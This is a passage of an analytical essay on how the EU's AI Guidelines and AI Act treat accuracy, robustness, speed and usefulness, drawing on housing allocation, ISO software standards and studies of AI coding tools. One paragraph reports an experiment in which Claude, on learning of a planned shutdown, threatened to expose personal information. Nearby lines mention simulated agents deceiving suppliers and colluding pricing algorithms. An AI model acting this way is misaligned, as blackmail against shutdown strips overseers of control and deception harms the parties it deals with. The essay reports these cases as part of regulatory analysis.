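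An agent chooses Ana and Ben over Carla. Under the rule of greatest need, all three decisions are correct, and its classification accuracy is 100%. Under the rule of longest wait, it should have rejected Ana and accepted Carla, so its accuracy is 33% for the same choice. Until somebody chooses a rule, neither "correct decision" nor an accuracy figure has any meaning here.

The problem remains if the council combines the rules. It could add one point to the need score for every month of waiting, which gives Ana 96 points, Ben 90 and Carla 76, so Ana and Ben get the places. With two points a month, Ana has 102, Ben 110 and Carla 112, so Ben and Carla get them. Carla overtakes Ana when the rate passes one and two-thirds points a month, and the council cannot determine from data whether the rate should be above or below that. Deciding how much worse a missed melanoma is than a false alarm was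 also a value judgement, but a biopsy could establish whether a mole was cancerous, while no test can establish whether Ana or Carla should have the flat.

Accuracy still has some use in this case. An agent makes a mistake if it rejects Ben, who gets a place under either rule, or if it reads Ana's six months as sixty. Once the council adopts a rule, the provider can measure how many decisions follow it, and the Act's duty to justify metrics would help to reveal the rule. The criticism is strongest where nobody has given the agent a rule, or where the rule doesn't settle the case, for instance because Ana uses a wheelchair and both free flats are up a flight of stairs.

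### Stable decisions without a right answer

Gardhouse and colleagues argue that measuring consistency does not solve this problem, because evaluators usually measure it as variation in accuracy or robustness over time. It therefore has the same weaknesses as those measures. If the council wanted to reward waiting but never said so, an agent that always favoured need could score 33% every month and count as perfectly consistent.

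This is a fair objection to the usual measure, but the council could test consistency another way, by giving the agent the same three files in January and June and checking whether it chooses the same two people. This test needs no correct answer, and it matters to applicants because people with identical files have a strong claim to identical treatment.

Gardhouse and colleagues consider robustness the best fit for agents because it concerns stable behaviour under changing conditions and does not assume a fixed standard. A tester could shuffle the files, or add a forged letter saying that Carla has priority, and check whether the decision changes. The newsroom shop would have failed such a test, and the tester would not have needed to know the right price for a can of cola. But robustness depends on standards more than they suggest, because someone has to decide which changes should not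 affect the decision, such as a forged letter, and which perhaps should, such as a real letter from Ana's doctor.

Some critics mainly object that the EU's AI Act treats robustness too narrowly. Article 15 is mostly about errors and faults, and its named remedies are backup and fail-safe plans, such as a second system that takes over when a component fails. For systems that continue to learn, it focuses on biased outputs that influence later decisions.

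An agent can do harm even when every component works. In one of Anthropic's experiments, Claude had a broad goal and access to the emails of a simulated company. When it read that managers planned to shut it down, it threatened to reveal personal information unless they cancelled the plan. A backup system would not have helped, because nothing had broken. Gardhouse and colleagues also mention pricing algorithms at German petrol stations that colluded to raise margins at drivers' expense. An inspector who examined only one station's software might miss the collusion.

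The text of the Act allows a broader reading. Article 15 covers errors that arise from a system's interaction with people or other systems, and Recital 75 refers to behaviour that is "harmful or otherwise undesirable". Gardhouse and colleagues accept that the duty might therefore extend to failures involving several agents. Until a court or a standard confirms this, the main practical guidance providers will find in Article 15 is to install backups.

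### What the other requirements cover

The Guidelines require more than accuracy, since technical robustness also means that systems "reliably behave as intended" and minimise unintended harm. The shop failed this standard because Anthropic intended it to make a profit. The blackmail also failed it, and so, arguably, did the deception of suppliers in the simulation, which harmed them even though the agents were pursuing their assigned goal.

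This reply works whenever somebody has a definite intention. If the council intends only that the agent allocate places fairly, then choosing Ana and choosing Carla are both "as intended", and the definition helps no more than accuracy did. A provider who ignores the broader wording also breaks no law.

For housing, the best of the replies is that human oversight is a separate requirement in both the Guidelines and the Act. An official could read the files and choose between Ana and Carla. This would leave the value judgement with a person whom applicants can challenge and voters can hold to account, though it would not reveal a correct answer.

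Human oversight takes a lot of work. If an official has 400 cases a week and needs five minutes for each, checking the agent takes more than 33 hours. The official will either save little time by using the agent or begin to approve its choices without reading them. Gardhouse and colleagues also consider the Act's oversight rules a poor match for systems built to work largely on their own. In Project Vend, human oversight stopped the onion contract, but only because an employee who knew of an obscure law happened to see the conversation.

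Article 9 of the Act requires providers of high-risk systems to manage and keep reviewing risks to health, safety and fundamental rights throughout a system's lifecycle. This duty applies even when a task has no single correct answer. The provider of the housing agent, for example, would have to consider whether a rule based on waiting time endangers people who have just fled a violent home. Gardhouse and colleagues call Article 9 a partial corrective to Article 15 because the process continues after release, and agents often fail only once they deal with real people.

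Article 9 is a partial solution because it covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information. It may not cover unforeseen harm from an agent's dealings with customers or other agents. The organisation that uses the agent decides which tools and permissions it gets, but its only duties regarding performance are to monitor the agent and keep logs. Article 9 would not cover the office shop's underpriced metal cubes, even if the shop were a high-risk system, because they do not threaten anyone's health, safety or rights.

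Many agents are general-purpose products, and their providers may hope to avoid these duties by prohibiting customers from using them for housing or other high-risk work. Gardhouse and colleagues explain that, under draft guidelines the Commission published in May 2026, a disclaimer in the terms of service is not enough if the provider's other materials indicate that such uses are feasible and foreseeable.

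The Act also requires the companies that make the most capable general-purpose models to test them and reduce "systemic" risks, meaning large-scale ones such as a loss of human control. These duties apply whatever customers build with the models. A voluntary code of practice describes how to meet them. A company following it might give an agent a long task, such as managing customer requests, and watch whether it starts to pursue the goal in harmful ways. Gardhouse and colleagues consider this the Act's most significant response to unreliable agents, though they expect it to work less well when an agent slips into bad strategies gradually. It would probably catch a model that blackmails its managers, but it isn't aimed at an agent that quietly prefers Ana to Carla, because that poses no systemic risk.

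## Two correct programs, one slow: speed and the standards that name it

The housing agent was hard to judge because its task had no single correct answer. Many computing tasks do have one, and the Guidelines' definition of accuracy is easy to apply to them. But the definition has another weakness for these tasks, because two programs can be equally accurate and robust while one is far better. This general objection follows from the Guidelines' wording. CISPA came close to it when it asked for real-time guarantees, but its concern was security.

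### A million records

Suppose an insurer wants to find duplicates in a list of one million records. One program compares every record with every other. A list of n records has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, or about 5 × 10¹¹ for a million records. At 10⁸ comparisons a second, the program takes roughly 83 minutes.

Another program uses a hash table, which stores data in numbered slots. It calculates a slot number from the contents of each record, so identical records always get the same number. Different records sometimes share a slot, so before storing a record, the program compares it in full with any already there to see whether one is identical. The program needs about a million steps, which take a hundredth of a second at the same speed.

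Both programs find every duplicate and nothing else, on any list, every time they run. Under the Guidelines' definitions they are equally accurate, reliable and reproducible, but hardly anyone would choose the slow one to search ten million records. It would take almost six days, and the fast one would take a tenth of a second. With 10,000 records, the slow program takes half a second, and few users would care about the difference.

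The fast program needs memory for its table, and someone who knows how it calculates slot numbers could submit records that all end up in the same slot, forcing it to compare nearly every pair. Programmers can prevent this by mixing a secret random number into the calculation. The Guidelines' part on resilience to attack would cover this weakness, but the Guidelines don't address slowness caused by the programmer.

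Speed also makes the requirement easier to meet. Testing the fast program on 1,000 lists of this size takes ten seconds. Testing the slow one takes 58 days, so its developers would probably run fewer tests and miss more faults. Similarly, few developers can train a neural network 100 times to measure the effect of chance, as Coakley and Gundersen did, unless each run is fairly short.

### Speed in the software quality model

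Software engineers have long had separate names for these qualities. SQuaRE (Systems and software Quality Requirements and Evaluation) is a family of standards for describing and measuring software quality, published by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). The current edition of its product quality model, ISO/IEC 25010 (ISO, 2023), lists nine main characteristics: functional suitability, performance efficiency, compatibility, interaction capability, reliability, security, maintainability, flexibility and safety.

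Correctness is one part of functional suitability. ISO defines it as the capability "to provide accurate results when used by intended users", which is close to the Guidelines' definition of accuracy. Speed comes under performance efficiency, which has three parts:

- time behaviour: whether response times and the amount of work done per unit of time meet the requirements
- resource utilization: whether the product stays within the specified amount of processor time, memory, energy or other resources
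- capacity: whether it can handle the required maximum, such as the number of simultaneous users or the size of a database.

The model also covers some of what people mean by a useful program. Functional appropriateness concerns whether the functions help people accomplish their tasks, for instance by leaving out unnecessary steps. The 2023 edition replaced "usability" with "interaction capability", a property of the product itself. Usability is now in a separate quality-in-use model, ISO/IEC 25019, because it depends on whether particular users achieve their goals effectively, efficiently and with satisfaction. The nine characteristics don't include elegance, though maintainability comes closest.

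Time behaviour is judged against the requirements, so if the insurer only asked for the duplicates by the next morning, the 83-minute program passes under SQuaRE, just as it does under the Guidelines' phrase "behave as intended". SQuaRE is more useful than the Guidelines when the insurer is writing the requirements. ISO lists checking whether requirements are comprehensive among the uses of the model, and anyone who works through its nine characteristics will reach time behaviour and have to decide how long is acceptable. Nothing in the Guidelines' four parts of technical robustness prompts that decision.

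### How to measure a delay

Another standard in the family, ISO/IEC 25023, gives formulas for measuring the characteristics. In a draft revision, ISO (2026) defines functional accuracy as 1 − A/B, where B is the number of test cases and A is the number that miss a specified threshold. If an image classifier gets 10 of 100 pictures wrong, its functional accuracy is 0.9, the same as its classification accuracy.

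The draft also has several measures of time. Response time runs until the user receives the first response, while turnaround time runs until the job is complete. A chatbot that shows its first word after half a second and finishes its answer after 40 seconds has a short response time and a long turnaround time. Throughput is the number of jobs completed per unit of time. Turnaround time adequacy is the share of jobs that finish within the required limit. For the two programs that find duplicates, the measures give these results:

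| Measure | Compares every pair | Uses a hash table |
|---|---|---|
| Functional accuracy | 1 | 1 |
| Mean turnaround time | 5,000 seconds | 0.01 seconds |
| Mean throughput | 0.72 lists an hour | 360,000 lists an hour |
| Turnaround time adequacy, six-hour limit | 1 | 1 |
| Turnaround time adequacy, one-minute limit | 0 | 1 |

Mean turnaround time lets a buyer compare the speed of products even if nobody has set a deadline. ISO also suggests comparing a new system with the one it replaces, for example by requiring that its mean response time be no longer than the old system's. A note in the draft adds that users typically do not consider a system high-quality if it only satisfies its requirements.

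An average delay can mislead as badly as a single accuracy figure. Suppose software that ranks emergency calls should respond within five seconds. It ranks 99 calls in one second each and takes 101 seconds for the hundredth. The mean is two seconds, which is within the limit, but one caller has waited over a minute and a half. The draft mentions percentiles as an alternative, but 99% of responses arrived within one second, so even the 99th percentile wouldn't reveal the long delay. The provider would have to report the longest delay as well.

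The draft's formula for response time adequacy also appears to contain an error. It divides the number of late responses by the number of response time requirements instead of the number of responses. With one requirement and three late responses, the result is −2, although the draft describes most of its measures as running from 0 to 1. The formula for turnaround time does not have this problem because it divides by the number of jobs measured.

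ISO sets no general thresholds, because acceptable values depend on the product and its users' needs. The AI Act leaves the "appropriate" level of accuracy open for much the same reason. A standard can therefore include speed without setting a limit such as half a second.

### The version for AI systems

ISO/IEC 25059, the standard that adapts SQuaRE to AI, does not support a model for AI in which correctness matters and speed does not. ISO (2023) published the first edition, which is also a European standard, and intends to replace it with a second edition, now in preparation. Voting on the draft closed on 12 March 2026, and CEN's *prEN ISO/IEC 25059* gives July 2027 as the publication date.

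The draft keeps time behaviour, resource utilization and capacity, with the same meaning as for other software. arc42's *ISO/IEC 25059*, a summary on a website about software quality, lists six additions to the general model: functional adaptability, environmental sustainability, user controllability, transparency, robustness and intervenability, which means that an operator can step in to prevent harm. The draft also changes the note on functional correctness to acknowledge that AI systems do not usually give correct results in all circumstances. The experts who wrote the draft therefore kept speed after considering how AI differs from other software.

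The draft defines robustness as the degree to which a system maintains its functional correctness "under any circumstances". This definition ignores delay. Suppose a translation system works well for ten users, but with 1,000 users it takes 100 times as long to produce equally correct translations. It is robust by this definition, although most of its users will give up waiting. The problem would fall under time behaviour or capacity in SQuaRE, but a developer using the Guidelines would have to place it under the looser wording about working properly in a range of situations.

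The standard is voluntary, and following it does not create a presumption of compliance with the AI Act. It also provides mostly terms and few tests. ISO/IEC 25058, a companion document with measures for AI systems, is under revision, and ISO reports that a working group has prepared a draft.

### The Guidelines beside SQuaRE

Soon after the expert group published the Guidelines, Kuwajima and Ishikawa (2019) compared them with SQuaRE. In *Adapting SQuaRE for Quality Assessment of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, they went through the pilot assessment list and tried to match each part of the seven requirements to a quality characteristic. Kuwajima worked at the car parts maker Denso, and both researchers wanted to help companies that were starting to build AI into their products.

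They matched accuracy to functional completeness and functional correctness. They matched general reliability, fallback plans and safety to reliability, security and freedom from risk. They treated reproducibility as evidence for an evaluation, not as a quality of the product. They matched no part of the Guidelines to performance efficiency.

The empty place in Kuwajima and Ishikawa's comparison is good evidence that the Guidelines omit speed as a technical quality, because the two researchers were looking for gaps in SQuaRE instead. They found many, including the lack of specific items for privacy, and proposed adding risks to human autonomy and risks from unfair bias. They concluded that SQuaRE did not cover most of the Guidelines, so their comparison does not show that SQuaRE is the better model overall. A company that used only SQuaRE in 2019 could have built a fast, correct system that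 discriminated against some of its users.

The study also considered a delay that users don't see directly, the time it takes to modify a product. SQuaRE measures this time, which for a neural network includes retraining. Kuwajima and Ishikawa pointed out that developers generally cannot predict how long training will take. Slow retraining can become a safety problem. If a pedestrian detector fails in snow, for example, cars drive with the fault until the detector is retrained.

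A later framework from Delft University of Technology defines performance more broadly. *Towards a multi-stakeholder value-based assessment framework for algorithmic systems* (Yurrita, Murray-Rust and colleagues, 2022) collects values from documents on AI ethics and divides each into criteria that people can check. Its five criteria for performance are correct predictions and the efficient use of memory, training, energy and data. The suggested measures include training time and estimates of energy consumption, but none of the criteria covers how long users wait for an answer.

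The sources behind the list help to explain why the Guidelines omit efficiency. Yurrita and colleagues based the correctness criterion partly on a review of published AI principles. They took the efficiency criteria from research by Birhane and colleagues on the values of machine learning, and they also based the memory and energy criteria on work by a group that modelled its AI ratings on energy labels. Researchers seem to value efficiency in their own work, but there is less reason to mention it in ethics documents, which are mainly about protecting people.

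### Accuracy bought with time

For many AI systems, speed affects accuracy. A language model can spend longer reasoning before it answers, which takes more computation and often gives better results. In tests by Kelly and colleagues, the gain was large for mathematics and small for images, so the extra time is probably worthwhile for solving equations but may help little with sorting photographs.

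An accuracy figure for such a model is incomplete without the time or cost required to achieve it. Suppose AI agent A completes 90 of 100 office tasks for a total of $50, and agent B completes 92 for $500. B's two additional successes cost $450, or $225 each, which may be cheap for reviewing large contracts but is absurdly expensive for renaming files. If A needs two minutes per task and B needs thirty, an employee could let A try all 100 tasks and complete the ten it failed by hand long before B was done, provided the failures were easy to recognise.

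Ranking by accuracy alone would put B first and encourage developers to spend any amount on another percentage point. Ranking by accuracy divided by cost could instead put a very cheap agent first even if it fails most of the time. It is better to report success, cost and time separately, for the same reason that a dermatologist needs both recall and precision. The buyer can then decide how much an additional success is worth.

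Article 15 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to declare a system's accuracy, but not how long the system takes to produce an answer. Under Article 13, the instructions for use must also describe the computing resources the system needs, where relevant. This gives the buyer some idea of what the system will cost to run, but computing resources alone do not determine how long a particular answer will take.

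### If the requirement is about harm

The expert group tied technical robustness to the principle of prevention of harm and never offered it as a complete account of good software. The European Commission's summary presents safety, accuracy, reliability and reproducibility as the only way to minimise and prevent unintentional harm. On this view, speed matters to the requirement where delay is dangerous, but a slow program that finds duplicates is a matter for the insurer and its supplier, and a document about trust does not need to discuss it.

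The reply works well for a braking system. Suppose two cars are travelling at 50 km/h, or 13.9 metres a second, and their detectors recognise a pedestrian equally well, but one detector responds 0.2 seconds later, so its car travels 2.8 metres further before braking. If both cars brake at 8 metres per second squared and the first stops just in front of the pedestrian, the second is still moving at about 24 km/h when it reaches the same point. The late detection is an obvious failure to prevent harm, and the detector's accuracy would not excuse it on any reasonable reading of the Guidelines.

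The group's emphasis on harm explains why it cared less about speed, but not why its definition of accuracy covers harmless errors and leaves out harmless delays. The definition applies to every AI system, including one that suggests films, where a bad suggestion harms nobody. The group asked for more accuracy where lives are at stake, but it did not limit the definition to dangerous uses. It could have treated speed the same way, as a quality that always matters to some degree and becomes crucial when people may get hurt.

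Whether a delay is a nuisance or a harm also depends on how often it occurs. If 10,000 hospital employees each make 50 searches a day and every search takes ten seconds longer than necessary, the hospitals lose almost 1,400 working hours a day. No single delay would trigger a fallback plan, but patients get less of the staff's time. In a tax office, the same delays would mostly cost money.

A better argument for leaving speed out is that many safeguards slow a system down. One of the expert group's examples of a fallback is a system that asks a human operator before it continues. If the requirement rewarded speed, a developer might remove the check to get a better score. But developers who follow the Guidelines already have to weigh qualities that conflict, such as accuracy and explainability. The requirement could also be that a system is fast enough for its use rather than as fast as possible,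 so developers would get no credit for skipping a check.

On balance, the harm-prevention reply justifies not making speed a general duty, but it does not justify leaving out any question about waiting times from ALTAI's section on accuracy. It would be enough to ask how late a result can arrive before it loses its value. The makers of the braking system would answer in milliseconds and the insurer might say "tomorrow morning", but both would have to think about it.

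### Energy and other resources

The Guidelines' requirement on societal and environmental well-being recommends assessing a system's development, deployment and use, for example by critically examining the energy and other resources used in training and choosing less harmful options. A slow program may fail this test even if nobody minds waiting. On a computer that draws 100 watts, comparing every pair of the million records uses about 0.14 kilowatt-hours, while the hash table needs about one joule, some 500,000 times less. If 1,000 insurers ran the slow program every night, they would use about 51,000 kilowatt-hours a year for no benefit.

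Energy use is a poor measure of speed, however. The insurer could divide the comparisons among 5,000 processors and have its answer in about a second, but the total work would stay the same, and so, roughly, would the energy used. A program that spends an hour waiting for a reply from another computer may use hardly any electricity and still delay everyone who depends on it. A developer who follows the Guidelines' environmental requirement would notice the wasted energy in the first case but not the delay in the second.

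The draft of ISO/IEC 25059 places environmental sustainability under performance efficiency, next to time behaviour. This makes sense because programmers often reduce both delay and energy use by removing unnecessary steps. The definition in CEN's text is less helpful because it describes a state in which the ecosystem is maintained for present and future generations, which no one can measure by testing a single program.

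EU law has so far regulated energy efficiency less strictly than accuracy. *Energy and resource efficiency*, a page by the German network regulator Bundesnetzagentur, explains that the voluntary codes of conduct under Article 95 of the AI Act should cover energy-efficient programming and the efficient design, training and use of AI. The Commission is also preparing a possible framework for measuring AI's energy consumption and emissions, and Digital Watch's *EU consultation closes on AI energy measurement* reports that its consultation covered everyday use as well as training. Measurements of everyday use would be especially relevant to a model that reasons at length before each answer, because that reasoning uses electricity as well as the user's time.

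## Programming tools and freelance work: correct output and usefulness

A program can be fast, correct and energy-efficient and still do nothing that anyone needs. A system's usefulness is how much better off users or others are with it than without it. This is harder to measure than speed because nobody can observe what would have happened without the system. AI programming tools offer some of the best evidence of usefulness because software companies record almost every change to their code, so researchers can follow the tools' output from the first line to the finished product.

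### Twice as many changes at one company

In June 2025, the technology chief of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to double their productivity with AI within a year. The company measured productivity in pull requests, which are proposed sets of code changes that colleagues usually review before the changes become part of the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

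The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. Some of this growth might have happened without AI, so He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adopting the tools with that of coworkers whose AI use did not change in the same months. By this method, output rose to about 1.5 times its earlier level. The median pull request also grew from 35 to 61 lines, so developers had not simply split their work into smaller pieces.

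The extra code caused no obvious trouble either. The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes, known as reverts, fell slightly. This is moderately good evidence that the code still worked, but little evidence that it was useful, since nobody has a reason to remove a button that breaks nothing, even if no customer ever clicks it. He and colleagues acknowledge that their checks do not show the value of the added code, and that counting reverts misses defects that nobody undoes and code that is hard to maintain.

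With this gain, each reviewer had to handle about twice as many pull requests, and the share reviewed by at least one person fell from 89% to 68%. Monthly spending on the main AI tool rose from $42 to $856 per developer between July 2025 and April 2026. To judge whether it was better off, the company would have to weigh these drawbacks against what the additional code earned or saved, and the study has no figure for that.

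### From code to finished software

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. The study matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, because many people who seem not to use AI today may be using it privately. The table gives the study's estimates for developers who adopted autocomplete, then agents that work alongside them, then agents that work alone.

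| Stage of production | Output relative to no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits (saved bundles of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases (versions ready for use) | 1.3 times |

Commits rose by 180% but releases by only 30%. Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to bottlenecks. Each stage of development combines the previous stage's output with human effort, such as reviewing, and the two are poor substitutes for each other. Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, where zero would mean that extra code cannot replace any human effort.

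A simplified version of their model shows how strong this effect is. Let c be the amount of code and h the human effort at the next stage. If both start at 1 and count equally, an elasticity of 0.25 gives

output = (½c⁻³ + ½h⁻³)^(−1/3)

Tripling the code while human effort stays the same raises output by 24%, and even unlimited code would raise it by only 26%. A company in this position would gain more from a tool that helped its reviewers than from one that wrote code faster.

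More releases do not necessarily benefit anyone. Demirer and colleagues also examined four marketplaces, including the Apple App Store and Google Play. The number of new apps has grown since mid-2025, but their total use in the first three months after launch did not rise in any marketplace. A larger share of new apps failed to reach a modest audience. The new apps may be poor, or good ones may need more time to find users, and the data cannot distinguish between these explanations.

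Usage is also an imperfect measure of usefulness. The researchers estimated usage from ratings or downloads, so an app that saves five people an hour a day scores lower than one that thousands download and stop using. The data exclude software that companies write for themselves. The study is strong evidence that benefit grows much more slowly than code, but does not show that the additional code brought no benefit.

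Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, found a similar pattern across 718 firms. After firms adopted AI agents, reviews took longer and a larger share of code changes needed revision. At the company He and colleagues studied, AI-written changes also took longer to review, but they did not need more rounds of revision. The difference matters because a backlog of good code is a staffing problem, while more revisions suggest worse code.

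### Trials of developers' speed

The most direct way to measure a tool's usefulness is to compare work with and without it. METR, a non-profit that tests the capabilities of AI systems, did this in early 2025. According to the abstract quoted in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*, 16 developers completed 246 tasks in mature projects they knew well, and METR randomly allowed or prohibited AI use for each task. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, although the developers believed it had made them faster.

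METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. With AI, tasks took 18% less time among developers from the first trial (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more) and 4% less among new recruits (15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero, so AI may have made no difference in either group.

METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low. Some developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants held back some tasks for the same reason. One said they avoided tasks that would take 20 hours by hand but only two with AI. The trial therefore missed many of the tasks where AI was likely to help most. It also measured time, but some developers reported that their code quality or amount of testing differed between the two conditions.

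A third design avoids the problem of participants choosing their own tasks by giving everyone the same one. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot published in November, gave participants eight hours to make a script run faster and randomly assigned them either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Since everyone had AI, the pilot does not measure the benefit of using AI over working without it. And because the researchers chose the task, the result does not show how much Fable 5 would help with the participants' own work.

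### Faster work and more valuable work

Time saved can still exaggerate the benefit, because people may spend the saved time on tasks that matter less. Suppose a researcher has 40 hours a week for data analysis. With AI, the same analysis takes 30 hours, and the researcher uses the other ten to build charts that would have taken 80 hours by hand. The week's output would have taken 120 hours without AI, so the researcher works three times as fast. But if the charts are worth only as much as 16 hours of analysis, the week's work is worth 56 hours of analysis instead of 40, or 1.4 times as much.

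These numbers resemble the answers in METR's (2026) survey of 349 technical workers. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, while the median gains reported on three questions about the value of their work ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. Even the lower figures may be too high. About 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and its own staff, who knew about the first trial, reported smaller gains than any other group. METR examined seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain in value. It could see public results from two, and judged both claims exaggerated.

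Outside programming, too, acceptable output does not always save time. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, surveyed 1,106 employed adults in the United States. Respondents used 66% of AI outputs unchanged or with minor edits. But they reported saving time on only 37% of tasks where AI did part of the work, and on 53% where it did most or all of it. Writing instructions and checking the result take time, even when the result needs no correction.

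### Code that passes the tests

AI developers often measure their models' programming ability with SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from open-source projects. A solution counts as correct if it passes automated tests. METR (2026) asked four people who maintain three of these projects to review 296 AI-written solutions as they would any other contribution. The reviewers did not know whether a person or an AI system had written the code.

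They would have rejected roughly half of the solutions that passed the tests. METR adjusted this figure for disagreement among reviewers, who accepted only 68% of human-written solutions that the projects had adopted. If reviewers accepted 34% of a model's solutions, for example, METR counted this as 50% of the human level. On average, the models' adjusted scores were 24 percentage points lower with human reviewers than with automated tests.

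Some rejected solutions did not solve the problem or broke other parts of the program. The tests had missed these faults, which are failures of accuracy as the Guidelines define it. Other rejected solutions worked but were wordy or ignored the project's conventions. The Guidelines' definition does not cover these faults, although they make the code less useful to the people who maintain it.

The models had one attempt and could not respond to comments, which human contributors normally do. The newest model tested, Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out in September 2025, and current models may do better. METR does not interpret the result as a permanent limit on what AI can do. The result is still a reason not to read a test score as the share of real problems that a tool would solve to its users' satisfaction.

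### Work for clients and employers

Freelance projects are a stricter test because a client has to be satisfied with the whole result. In *Remote Labor Index* (2025), Mazeika and colleagues gave AI agents real projects that clients had paid professionals to do. The index is the share of projects where evaluators judge the agent's work at least as good as the professional's. This standard works for tasks without a single correct answer. Andon Labs' simulated shop was also such a task, and it used a bank balance as the measure.

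In October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3% by November 2026, while Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored about 21%. Agents became far more useful to clients in about a year, but even the best one still failed on most projects.

The index leaves out some of what clients care about. Suppose a professional charges $500 for a logo and an agent produces a slightly worse one for $5. The agent fails, but a small charity might prefer the $5 one. An agent can also pass by perfectly producing a brochure that a client commissioned but nobody reads. Payment is good evidence that the client expected the work to be useful, but the work may still turn out not to be.

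Employers can judge models by the standards they set for their own staff. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work and graded the results by hand. All six fell short of the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees on every task, though two Claude models reached a contractor's level when analysing a data centre. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% of the employee standard, 17 percentage points less than Claude Fable 5.2, even though the two score almost the same on Epoch AI's index of benchmark results.

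A buyer who looked only at benchmarks would have missed this difference. In research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, rely on their first attempts and struggle to identify the key findings. A report can have these faults even if every statement in it is true. The models also preferred their own output to better human work, so asking them to grade themselves would not have revealed the problem. However, the tasks all come from one research organisation, and an employer with more routine work might rank the models differently or find them all good enough.

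### The assumption that AI works

Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *The Fallacy of AI Functionality*, argue that policymakers often debate how to make AI fair, explainable and trusted without first asking whether a system works or "provides any benefits at all". Auditors of hiring software, for example, check whether it selects enough people from each protected group but rarely whether it can identify good employees. If it cannot, nobody should use it, so there is little point in balancing its accuracy against its fairness.

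To show that failures are common, Raji and colleagues examined 283 cases from 2012 to 2021 and sorted the causes into four groups:

- impossible tasks, such as inferring from a face whether someone is a criminal
- engineering failures, such as a formula for disability benefits based on faulty records
- failures after release, for instance when lighting or users' behaviour differs from the tests
- false or exaggerated claims about what a product can do.

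The cases come from a public collection of incidents, so they show how systems fail but not how often. AI has also improved greatly since 2022, as the freelance results show. This weakens the claim that many products do not work, but not the demand that somebody check whether a product works before its release.

Raji and colleagues do not mention the Guidelines by name, but they criticise the OECD's principles because they promote robust and trustworthy AI without explicitly requiring basic functionality. They are less critical of the EU's draft AI Act, which included performance checks before a product reaches the market, but they think it gave functionality too little emphasis.

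Half of the criticism fails when applied to the Guidelines. The expert group required systems to make correct judgements, work properly in a range of situations and behave as intended. It also used its pilot list to ask developers whether a product meets its goals. A developer who followed this advice would probably have noticed that software for detecting benefit fraud was wrong in most cases.

Whether a system benefits people is harder to answer. Raji and colleagues recount how officials in Columbus, Ohio, celebrated self-driving shuttles while residents of a poorer neighbourhood could not use the city's transport apps because they lacked a bank account, credit card or mobile data. The shuttles could have driven perfectly without helping those residents.

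### Benefit in the Guidelines

The Guidelines do call for maximising the benefits of AI, while preventing and minimising its risks, in their introduction. In a passage on conflicts between ethical principles, they add that overall benefits should "substantially exceed the foreseeable individual risks". Read strictly, this means that even a harmless system would fail if it had no benefits.

The group does not explain how to measure the benefits or the individual risks. Suppose software that detects tax fraud saves a million taxpayers €20 each a year, or €20 million in total, but wrongly accuses 100 people, some of whom lose their homes before they can clear their names. The individual risk could be counted as a 1 in 10,000 chance of a false accusation or as the ruin of a family, which sounds far worse. "Substantially" could mean that the benefits must be twice as large as the risks or a hundred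 times as large. A tax office and a citizens' group could therefore interpret the guidelines differently and reach opposite conclusions about the software.

No general formula would settle such disputes, and the members of the expert group had already struggled to agree on the principle of doing good. But the group could have asked developers how they will find out whether people are better off with a system than without it. The developer of a programming tool might run a trial like METR's. An office could simply record how long a task takes in the month before it buys the software and in the month after.

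METR's difficulties are the best argument against requiring more than this. Its first result was out of date within a year, and its second trial was hard to run because developers would no longer work without AI. A small company could not be expected to solve problems that specialists struggled with, but it could at least state what benefit it expects and what evidence would change that expectation.

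Buyers can arguably judge usefulness for themselves. A company that gains nothing from a programming tool can cancel its subscription, and Raji and colleagues point out that American warranty law already requires goods to be fit for their ordinary purposes. This is a good reason to leave most office software alone, but it does not help people who never chose the system. Unemployment claimants in Michigan, for example, could not cancel the software that wrongly flagged more than 20,000 cases as benefit fraud. One of the people accused had to file for bankruptcy.

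### Trustworthiness and function

In *Trustworthy artificial intelligence* (2023), the philosophers Mona Simion and Christoph Kelp argue that an AI system is trustworthy if it meets the obligations that follow from its function. A thermometer's function is to show the temperature, so it ought to show the correct temperature. This account offers a way to connect usefulness with trust. It also treats safety and explainability as part of trustworthy AI because systems need them to fulfil their functions properly.

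How much usefulness this includes depends on what gives a thing its function. If the designer's intention determines the function, the town's letter-sorting software with 40 needless categories is trustworthy, because it sorts exactly as intended. Many philosophers hold that a thing can also get a function from its history. For example, the heart's function is to pump blood because pumping blood kept earlier animals alive, which is why animals still have hearts.

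On this second view, an AI system's function includes some of its benefits. If companies keep a programming tool because it helps them finish software, then that is its function. A new version that writes ten times as much correct code but delays every release would fail at that function, and so would be less trustworthy. This view fits how people speak of a reliable tool better than the Guidelines' definition of accuracy does. It also resembles SQuaRE's criterion of whether a product's functions help people accomplish their tasks.

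However, the account covers only the benefits that explain why a system exists, and these may not go to its users. A video app may be kept running because it holds people's attention and so earns advertising money. Holding their attention would then be its function, and it could do this very well even if they regretted the time they spent watching.

### Robust technology and bad ends

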